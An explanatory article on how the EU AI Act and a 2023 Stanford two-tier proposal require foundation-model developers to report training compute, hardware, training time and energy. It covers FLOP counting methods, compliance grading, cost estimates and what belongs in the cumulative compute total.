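# Tiered disclosure duties for foundation models: reporting training compute, hardware and energy

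## What are developers asked to report, and what do the units mean?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots are the best-known examples. Training one takes very large amounts of computation, chip time and electricity, and since 2023 legislators and researchers have drafted rules that would require developers to report those amounts. Many of the rules are tiered, with basic duties for most developers and heavier ones for developers of the most powerful or most widely used models.

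The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which for practical purposes means the same thing as "foundation model". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that firms can build into many different systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

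### How a training run works

A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. The parameters determine the model's output for any input. A small model has around a billion parameters, and the largest have trillions.

Training sets the values of the model's parameters. The developer gathers and cleans a huge body of text, and software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Each step is ordinary multiplication and addition, but training is difficult because there are so many steps.

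A single chip would need decades to train even a modest model, so developers spread the work over many chips. They usually use graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for computer graphics and are good at doing many calculations at once. The chips sit in a data centre, a building full of networked servers, and constantly exchange results so that they all work on the same version of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), this first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for leading models. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers. Regulators and researchers disagree on whether to count its computation in the reported total.

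### The four quantities in one small run

Computers store most of the numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which have a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on such numbers. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes it more simply as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition. The AI Act's definition also includes an "assignment", the act of storing a value. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the whole training run, and it rises with the number of parameters and tokens.

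A hardware unit is one chip of a named type, such as an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The type matters because some chip generations are several times faster than others. Time is commonly measured as wall-clock time, from the start of training to its end, or in GPU-hours, which add up the hours of every chip. A run that uses 1,000 GPUs for 10 hours of wall-clock time takes 10,000 GPU-hours. Energy is the electricity the run consumes, in kilowatt-hours, and emissions are the greenhouse gases released in generating that electricity.

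Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for ten days. NVIDIA lists the chip's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in BFLOAT16, a 16-bit number format. That figure assumes that two out of every four values are zero and need no arithmetic. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates a top speed of about 989 trillion without that assumption. Real programs run below the peak. Sander (2026), in *Completing the GPU Performance Picture*, distinguishes the theoretical peak of chips made by AMD, a rival of NVIDIA, from the highest speed they sustain in tests and the speed they typically reach. For this example, assume each H100 runs at 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the 989 trillion peak, and draws 700 watts, the maximum in NVIDIA's specification.

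| Quantity | Invented run | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,000 H100 GPUs | a count |
| Wall-clock time | 10 days | 240 hours, or 864,000 seconds |
| Chip time | 240,000 GPU-hours | 1,000 chips × 240 hours |
| Training compute | about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOPs | 1,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 per second × 864,000 seconds |
| Energy, chips only | 168,000 kWh | 1,000 chips × 0.7 kW × 240 hours |
| Emissions | about 50 tonnes of CO2 | 168,000 kWh × 0.3 kg per kWh |

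10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. The last two rows are simplified. A full energy figure also includes the rest of the servers and the cooling of the building, which engineers summarise in a ratio called power usage effectiveness. The 0.3 kg is an assumed carbon intensity, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity supply. At a sixth of that intensity, the same run would emit about 8 tonnes.

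With 500 chips at the same speed, the run would take twenty days, but GPU-hours, compute and energy would not change. With NVIDIA's older A100, running at the same 40% of its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the computation would take about 760,000 GPU-hours, more than three times as many, but the FLOP total would be the same. A FLOP figure therefore measures the amount of arithmetic, but not how long it took, which machines did it or how much electricity they used.

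The invented run is small by industry standards. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates that training Qwen3-1.7B, an openly available model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOPs in 2025, nearly 300 times the invented run, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

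### Amounts and rates

FLOPs (floating-point operations) measure an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed. The usual abbreviations make the two easy to confuse. NVIDIA writes "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, and Sander writes "Peak FLOPs" for a speed, although AI policy papers use "FLOPs" for a total.

Some policy documents have confused total operations with operations per second. Hub France IA's *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024), an industry statement on the negotiations over the Act, describes a proposed tier for very capable models as based on computing power in "floating point operations per second". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces compute thresholds in the same way, then lists values such as 10^25, which make sense only as totals. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP/s would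 cover nobody, because reaching that speed would take about ten billion H100s running at their peak. But the 1,000 chips of the invented run would reach a total of 10^25 FLOPs in 289 days.

The error also distorts comparisons. The forum discussion *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* records a message that compared the human brain, at "10^16 flops", with the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 10^23. The writer concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times as much compute as the brain, but the brain figure is in operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is a total number of operations. If both numbers are right, training GPT-3 took as many operations as a brain performs in ten million seconds, a little under four months.

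Multiplying a speed by time gives an amount. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, do this for one A100 running at its top speed for a week and get 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) borrows the terms "stock" for the amount and "flow" for the speed. It also describes the petaFLOP/s-day, a unit whose name shows the multiplication: a speed of 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. The invented run comes to 4,000 petaFLOP/s-days.

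Power and energy are also easy to confuse. Power, in kilowatts (kW), is the rate at which equipment draws energy. Energy, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), is the amount it draws over a period. The chips in the invented run draw a constant 700 kW for 240 hours. A developer who reported "700" in a field meant for kilowatt-hours would understate the energy by a factor of 240, because 700 kWh is only one hour's consumption. Reports on data centres often give their size in megawatts, which is also a unit of power, so readers can't calculate the energy of a training run from that figure without the hours of operation.

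### Disclosure duties and who receives the figures

A disclosure duty requires a developer to provide information, while a duty to act requires it to do something with the model, such as test it for dangerous abilities or protect it against theft. A duty only to report energy use doesn't limit that use, so a developer can comply even if the figure is alarming.

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) sorts the Act's requirements for these models into disclosures and duties to act. Most of the 25 requirements it counts are disclosures, and the duties to act fall mainly on the upper tier. The two categories overlap in places. The paper lists incident reporting among the practices a developer must put in place, although it ends in a report to the authorities. A duty to disclose energy use also requires a developer that has never metered its training runs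 to start metering, or at least to produce an estimate.

They also sort by who gets the information, which may be the public, a government body, or the "downstream" firms that build products on the model. The same figure can have quite different effects depending on who receives it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) put a two-tier proposal to EU negotiators that would have had developers publish computation, hardware, time and energy on their websites. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers under the AI Act give documentation of computing resources and energy to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, only when the Office requests it. Downstream firms get separate documentation, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

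Bommasani and colleagues think it is much less obvious how confidential disclosure will lead to accountability, since so few people can see the information. Developers counter that some limits on disclosure are necessary to protect trade secrets, and Bengio and colleagues partly accept this argument. Its strength depends on the item, since the energy total of a finished run probably helps a competitor less than a detailed account of the training method.

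Supporters of disclosure have three aims, and the four quantities do not serve them equally well. The first is oversight of powerful models. Heim and Koessler want regulators to know early about models that might cause large-scale harm, and training compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. The second is environmental accountability, for which energy and emissions are the relevant figures and FLOPs are a poor substitute. The third is to help downstream firms understand a model's abilities and limits and meet their own legal obligations. The case for reporting compute is weakest for this third aim. The Commission's account of what these firms must receive covers intended tasks, technical integration and training data, but does not mention computing resources or energy. A firm could still use an energy figure to estimate the footprint of its own product.

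### Tiers, and the two uses of a FLOP figure

A tier is a class of models whose developers share a set of duties. *Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023) compares tiers to income tax brackets, where thresholds sort people into groups and the rate rises with each group. The comparison is inexact because a higher tax rate applies only to the income above the threshold, while the developer of a model that crosses into a higher tier must meet all of that tier's duties.

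Lawmakers can decide which duties apply to a model based on the kind of company that develops it, the resources used to build it, its performance in tests, or its effect on society, such as how many people use it. The EU chose training compute, which is a measure of resources. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOPs of training compute, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOPs, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and belongs in the upper tier.

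A law can use FLOPs both as a figure that developers report and as the threshold that decides which developers have which duties. People can favour one use and reject the other. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the focus on FLOP thresholds misplaced, because more efficient training methods keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires, but it describes public disclosure of FLOPs as beneficial. Bommasani warns against tiers based on compute alone, and the Stanford proposal two weeks later still had every covered developer report its FLOPs. The two uses are connected, though, because, as Bommasani points out, most companies do not publish their compute, and without this information a government cannot tell which of them a proposed threshold would cover.

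Thresholds and published figures also call for different degrees of precision. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, but they argue that the exact details of the count are not critical because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. That is mostly right for a threshold. The invented run, at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, lies above the lower EU line and far below the upper one, so a count that was off by a factor of two would leave it in the same tier. The same error would be serious in a published figure, because anyone who used it to compare the energy efficiency of two models could rank them in the wrong order.

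## What did the two-tier proposal of 2023 ask for?

In late 2023, talks on the EU's AI Act stalled over foundation models. The text had to be agreed between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission (which had drafted the law in 2021). On 1 December, five researchers writing for Stanford CRFM published *Towards compromise*, a two-tier draft of rules for these models. They offered it as common ground between the negotiators and wrote that it was not their view of ideal regulation. Most of its reporting items rework a text the Parliament had already adopted.

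### The Parliament's draft and the June 2023 grading

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. Annex VIII, Section C of the text on EUR-Lex (the EU's official law database) lists what every foundation model developer would have to enter in an EU register. Item 7 is a description of training resources, "including computing power required, training time", and other information about the model's size and power. It specifies no unit, so a developer could have answered in FLOPs, in GPU-hours or only in general terms.

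Article 28b of the same text, rather than that list, covered energy. It set a duty to reduce energy use and to design models so that people could measure and log the models' consumption. These duties applied to foundation models of any size. The Parliament also wanted the Commission to write guidelines on how to measure consumption.

The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, graded ten developers against the draft. They counted 22 requirements, picked the 12 that outsiders could check from public information, and scored each developer from 0 to 4 on each. Two of them scored everything separately and mostly agreed.

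The *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* gives one compute point for each of four disclosures: the model's size; the training time together with the number and type of chips; the training FLOPs; and context, such as who supplied the computing. The four energy points are for energy use, emissions, an account of the measurement, and steps taken to reduce either figure. *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reproduces the scores:

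| Model | Compute (of 4) | Energy (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, LLaMA, GPT-NeoX | 4 each | 4 each |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 4 | 3 |
| Luminous | 1 | 0 |
| Cohere Command | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude, Jurassic-2 | 0 each | 0 each |
| All ten (of 40) | 17 | 16 |

Almost all developers had published either nearly everything on the rubric or nearly nothing. Those that released their models openly were in the first group, and those that sold access to closed models were in the second. In its GPT-4 paper, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out the hardware and training compute. BLOOM came first across all 12 requirements with 36 points out of 48, while Anthropic got 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha got 5, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

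The grading works well as a survey of what was public in June 2023, but less well as a test of legal compliance. It is especially weak on energy, because Article 28b required developers to design models so that their energy use could be measured, while the rubric rewarded developers for publishing the measurements. The authors warned that their reading of the draft was not "genuine statutory interpretation".

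They also concluded that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's scores on each requirement gives 42 points out of 48, so between them the two developers had already done most of what the draft required. But all of the points for compute and energy come from BLOOM, which a research collaboration built and released openly. This shows that a developer can produce the figures, but not that a company guarding its methods from competitors could publish them at no commercial cost.

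One recommendation from June anticipated the later proposal. Under it, only the most influential developers would have to make some further disclosures, such as how people use their models, much as the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms.

### Negotiating positions in the autumn

The Commission took up the idea of tiers at the talks of 2 and 3 October. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a press account of a spoken suggestion that all foundation models follow good practices such as documentation, and that those with significant impact have further duties such as outside audits. Nobody had settled where to draw the line between the tiers, although one source told the press that size could be a criterion.

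Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, circulated a more detailed plan for the session of 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed, describes three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" models, identified by computing power, would have additional duties. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with many registered users.

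The signatories rejected the compute threshold but supported disclosure. Their counterproposal required every developer to document its model's environmental impact and training process. Developers who published the model and most of this documentation would have no further duties, while those who kept the model closed would face outside testing and audits. Aleph Alpha endorsed the documentation duty but did not yet meet it publicly, having scored one point out of eight on compute and energy four months earlier.

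In an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google opposed thresholds based on compute, user numbers or training data, arguing that none of them measures risk. It said that if lawmakers did want an extra tier, the tier should depend on how models perform in tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It conceded that such tests were not yet well established, and wanted voluntary codes to work out the details. Google objected less strongly to disclosure duties, warning mainly against requirements that would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

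According to Stanford CRFM, France, Germany and Italy wanted minimal requirements, which they called "mandatory self-regulation". The French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the Act's burden. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, asked for requirements on foundation models because many of its members would build on those models and would otherwise bear the legal duties alone.

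The Stanford proposal treated transparency as the one requirement common to the Parliament's text, the Spanish plan and the paper from the three governments. It therefore put disclosure in the lower tier, which applied to everyone, and kept most duties to act for the upper tier.

### What every developer would publish

Under the proposal, each developer would register its model in a public EU database and publish a transparency report there, on its own website and wherever it distributed the model. Two items in the report concern resources. The "Compute" item covers "the amount of computing power, hardware, and time used in the development" of the model. The "Environment" item covers energy and emissions, or else the operator and location of the hardware.

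The authors attached notes to fill gaps in the Parliament's wording. The notes say developers should report computing power in FLOPs and hardware in relevant units. The example given for hardware is the number of NVIDIA A100-80GB GPUs, which specifies the chip and its memory as well as the count. The authors did not define training time and wanted lawmakers to require standards bodies to do so. They also left "development" undefined. It could mean only the final training run or also include earlier experiments and failed runs, which could give a very different total.

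A disclosure from the following year shows why training time needs a definition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports new figures from Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses. Writer trained on 1,024 A100-80GB GPUs for 74 days and reported this as 910,000 GPU-hours. But 1,024 GPUs running continuously for 74 days would total 1.82 million GPU-hours, almost exactly twice as many.

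Writer reported using 8.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, which helps locate the problem. Spread over 1.82 million GPU-hours, that is about 125 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 40% of the A100's top speed, which is ordinary. Over 910,000 GPU-hours, it would be 80%, which is implausibly high for a run of this kind. The lower GPU-hour figure is probably a mistake, or the result of a counting rule that Writer did not explain. Readers could not have noticed this from the GPU-hours alone.

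### Energy, or the hardware's operator and location

The environment item offers an alternative because many developers rent their chips. Measuring energy and emissions directly usually requires information about the particular data centre, which a cloud company may not share with its customers. The Stanford proposal therefore lets a developer state who operates the hardware and where it is, on the reasoning that outsiders could combine this with the chip count and training time to make a reasonable estimate.

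The arithmetic is the same as for the hypothetical run of 1,000 H100s. The operator's name helps estimate the allowance for servers and cooling, since large cloud companies often publish average efficiency figures for their data centres. The location helps estimate the carbon intensity of the electricity.

In Writer's run, for example, 1,024 A100s would use about 727,000 kWh in 74 days if each drew 400 watts, the maximum for the server version of the chip. Adding 10% to 50% for everything else gives about 800,000 to 1,090,000 kWh. Writer reported 812,000 kWh, near the bottom of that range. This match is weaker evidence than a match with a meter reading would be, because Writer may have calculated its figure in the same way. An outsider starting from the 910,000 GPU-hours would have got only 364,000 kWh for the chips, because an error in training time causes a proportional error in the energy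 estimate.

Location affects emissions more than it affects energy use. Writer reported 207 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or about 0.25 kg per kWh. The same electricity would have caused about 41 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kWh, and 487 tonnes on one that emits 0.6 kg.

Many developers could have used the alternative at once. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten developers in October of that year, found that five had disclosed who owned their hardware, while only one had disclosed its energy use. However, none earned the point for the amount of compute, and only two earned the point for hardware. An outsider who knows the operator and location still cannot estimate anything without a chip count and a training time, so the alternative only works if developers also comply fully with the compute item.

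Another weakness in the drafting is that the requirement puts "OR" between the two options, although the explanatory note offers the alternative of naming a data centre to developers who do not know their energy use. Read literally, the requirement means a company that meters every server could name a data centre and withhold the readings.

Within days, the negotiators proposed similar duties. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, from early December 2023, would require all developers to document FLOPs, training time and "known or estimated" energy consumption. A developer that does not know its energy consumption could rely on information about its computing resources. Unlike the Stanford draft, the proposal would have developers give these figures to the authorities on request, not to the public.

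### The upper tier

The developer of a "high-impact" model would have to meet all the duties of the lower tier and also secure the model against theft, test it by attacking it ("red-teaming"), give independent auditors access and report harmful incidents. The extended transparency report in this tier would add information about risks and the model's permitted behaviour, but no further figures on compute or energy.

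The tier does add a duty to act on energy. Developers would have to use applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste, and design their models so that people can measure and log the consumption of energy and other resources. Where technically feasible, the logging would extend to other environmental effects over the system's whole life, including its use after release. The Stanford proposal takes this passage almost word for word from Article 28b but applies it only to this tier, whereas the Parliament had applied it to all foundation models.

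The duty would not apply until the EU's standards bodies had published the relevant standards, but it is unclear how much of the duty has to wait. The suspension comes directly after the sentence on efficiency and before the one on logging, so a regulator could argue that logging should start immediately. Developers could answer that nobody can log consumption consistently without a standard.

To decide which models belong in this tier, the authors wanted evidence of their effect on society. They suggested seven stand-ins for impact and explained how a regulator might obtain each number:

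| Possible measure | Where the number would come from |
|---|---|
| Customers or organisations that pay for the model | The developer |
| Applications built on it | Distributors, or market surveillance |
| High-risk AI systems built on it | The EU register |
| Users of all those applications | Distributors, or market surveillance |
| Users of the high-risk systems | The EU register |
| High-risk areas, such as employment, that those systems cover | The EU register |
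| Queries to the model | Distributors, or market surveillance |

The register could supply three of the numbers if every maker of a high-risk system had to declare which foundation models it relied on. According to the proposal, these declarations would also solve the problem of openly released models, whose developers cannot see who uses them. The proposal compared the arrangement to scientific citation, where anyone can measure a paper's influence because later papers have to name it.

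The proposal set no threshold for any of the seven, because too little information about impact was public. The AI Office would choose the threshold and have the power to change it quickly. The Digital Services Act offered a precedent for a numerical threshold. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*).

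Google's paper contains a fair objection to this approach. Regulators learn the number of users only after release, and a model with few users can still do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors. The delay matters little for energy logging, which a regulator can require for later training runs, but it matters a great deal for security and red-teaming, because a dangerous model could stay in the lower tier during its first months on the market. The Stanford proposal allowed for other measures if no workable measure of impact existed by 2025 or 2026, and the final Act used training compute, with a default threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

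The proposal would exempt students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups, but it does not work out the details. Its lower tier covers "any commercial model provider or well-resourced entity", so even a start-up with three employees would have to file a transparency report.

### How cheap is disclosure?

The Stanford authors argued that the lower tier would impose "minimal marginal compliance cost", meaning it would add little expense to what developers already do for their own purposes. They gave no figures in euros, but described the data sources, the data summary and the account of risks as having "some cost", and nearly everything else, including both resource items, as having a "minimal" one. They reasoned that developers probably track compute anyway to make business decisions. This is convincing, since a company that spends millions on chips or cloud time will have invoices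 for them.

The proposal justifies the environment item on the grounds that developers "know their compute providers", although it predicts some difficulty over location. This reason concerns the effort of naming the operator. It is little guide to the effort of metering a training run, which could be substantial for a developer without access to the data centre's equipment.

The authors acknowledged that their cost estimate covered the technical work of obtaining the information but not legal work, that they lacked developers' practical knowledge, and that their judgments might be inaccurate. The true cost would also depend on how strictly regulators and standards bodies interpreted each item. The authors did not confidently estimate the cost of the upper tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such models.

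Social media gives some reason for caution. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on transparency reports, acknowledge that platforms faced substantial costs because they had to build systems to measure their activities and maintain those systems across many countries. Training figures are easier to report because a finished run has one FLOP total and one chip count. The comparison applies better to the seven measures of impact, which would need updating for as long as the model stayed in use.

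The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, put numbers on the burden in the same month. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that complying with the whole of Article 28b would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. The low figure is for a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs and the high one for 10^24. At 10^24 the estimate has these parts:

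| Part of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| Internal evaluations: five staff for three months | €362,500 |
| External evaluations | about €101,000 |
| Quality management system | about €330,000 |
| Technical documentation | €20,000 to €30,000 |

Documentation would cost at most 0.05% of the assumed investment of €60.7 million. The rest of the 1.34% pays for testing the model and running a system of internal controls, so the full figure is many times the cost of disclosure. The Future Society took the documentation figure from the Commission's 2021 study of high-risk AI systems, which are products with a defined use, and assumed that it would also apply to foundation models.

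The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips, arguing that cloud companies often could not supply clusters large enough for the leading models. It added €41 million for a year's salaries, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, and used the same sum for every size of model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs, salaries make up two-thirds of the total.

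The proportions would be quite different for a smaller company. At 40% of their top speed, A100s need about 2.2 million GPU-hours to perform 10^24 FLOPs, which is roughly 1,000 chips running for three months. A developer might well rent the chips, and at an assumed €2 per GPU-hour would pay about €4.5 million. The full cost of Article 28b would then equal 18% of the computing bill, though documentation would still be under 1%.

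So the claim of minimal cost still holds for reporting FLOPs, chip counts and training time, even when the cost is measured against a much smaller total. It remains untested for energy, because The Future Society's estimate leaves out metering costs. The estimate also goes no lower than 10^24 FLOPs, although the Stanford proposal would have covered the many commercial models below that size.

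## How is training compute counted in FLOPs?

Developers usually estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting them directly. They base the estimate either on the chips they used or on the size of the model and its training data. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains both methods and lists the work that belongs in the total. The guidelines, which the Commission published on 18 July 2025, do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

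### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOPs, N is the number of chips, and L is the number of seconds they were in use. H is the chip's theoretical top speed in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that speed achieved during the run. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

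One of the annex's examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. At 3,600 seconds an hour, that is about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Each chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 50% utilisation the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, which the annex gives as 6.5 × 10^23.

The GPU-hours in this example come from the model's public documentation, but the 50% utilisation is an assumption. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), give a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Utilisation figures from monitoring software can mislead because they often measure the share of time a chip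 was active. A chip can show 100% on that measure while doing arithmetic at 40% of its top speed.

### The architecture method and the origin of the 6

The architecture method does not need any information about the chips. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the chip performs two operations: it multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass calculates how much the parameter contributed to the error, which determines how far to shift it, and also passes the error back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes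 one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six.

The annex applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs

D includes repeated tokens. Another model in the annex trained on a set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The same reasoning gives the number of operations for other kinds of work. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, each of those parameters needs four operations per token instead of six, because the chip does not compute a correction for it.

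### Long texts and partly active models

The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more arithmetic as texts get longer, although the number of parameters stays the same. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention adds a fraction of roughly T / (12 × W) to the total, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the count of numbers it uses to represent each token.

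Erben and colleagues measure the error for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula misses about 6%. Because the model's width is 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the formula's count at 8,000 tokens but 67% at 131,000. If Meta had used the longer texts throughout, the formula would have missed about 40% of the FLOPs. The error is larger for narrower models at the same text length.

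The Commission tries to deal with this in a footnote, which says that the formula suits models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the text length. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper the footnote cites, the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, compares the text length with the model's width. Read literally, the footnote would let a developer use the formula for a model with 1 billion parameters on any text much shorter than 12 billion tokens, so the condition would always be met.

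Mixture-of-experts models are a larger problem. They contain many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Using only the active parameters as P gives 6 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25. Using all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is twenty times as much and above the threshold.

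For a mixture-of-experts model, P in the compute formula should count only the active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for a given token. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an April draft, defined P as the active parameters. The final annex instead defines P as all the parameters, restricts the formula to "some dense" models, and gives no formula for mixtures of experts. Developers of those models must use a more general rule in the annex, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. This rule also counts only the active parameters, but the April wording was clearer.

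### How well the methods agree

The April draft calculated training compute for one example model using two methods. The architecture method gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOPs, based on 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The hardware method gave 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs, based on 35,000 hours on A100 chips at 56% utilisation.

Close agreement between the architecture and hardware estimates can be partly circular. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens they process per second by the operations each token should need given the model's architecture, then dividing by the chips' top speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula just gives the architecture estimate again. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if the developer measured utilisation another way.

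Across 23 estimates for real models, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The gap can be larger, as in the Commission's H100 example. Under the architecture formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, but the largest training set among the annex's other examples has 36 trillion. Either the real utilisation was far below 50%, or the GPU-hours include work that the formula does not cover. Even so, the total would drop below the lower EU line of 10^23 only if utilisation were under 8%.

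The JRC study describes different weaknesses in each method. The hardware method captures everything the chips do, including unusual training techniques, but it can't separate activities on the same chip, which is a problem when a rule excludes some of them. It also misses work on hardware outside the developer's control, such as when the developer pays to use another company's model. The architecture method requires a developer to understand every phase of training in detail. An outsider using it needs the model's design and dataset size, which companies often keep secret.

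Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a company's techniques. They would still require developers to report both estimates, and would classify the model by an average of the two. They recommend a geometric mean in their main text but a harmonic mean in their annex. The Commission instead lets each developer choose which method to use.

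### What belongs in the total

A formula gives the compute used in a piece of work, but a developer still has to know which pieces to count. The Commission uses two definitions. For models below the upper tier, training compute means only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model belongs in the upper tier, a developer needs the "cumulative" total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

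| Work | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Passes that update the parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
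| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to select those 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

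Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They argued that such data resembles any other dataset, and that a company generating data itself should not be worse off than one that buys it. But the AI Act's explanatory text includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, so the Commission could not easily exclude it.

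Generating training data can take a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training passes would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the generation too, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

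The rule on weights, which applies when a developer averages several trained models into one or starts from the parameters of an existing model, can produce very high totals. If a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOPs, into one mixture of experts, the total under the Commission's rule is at least 10^26 FLOPs. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten figures because, they argue, combining models does not add their abilities together. They concede that a developer could exploit their approach by splitting its compute among many models of similar size.

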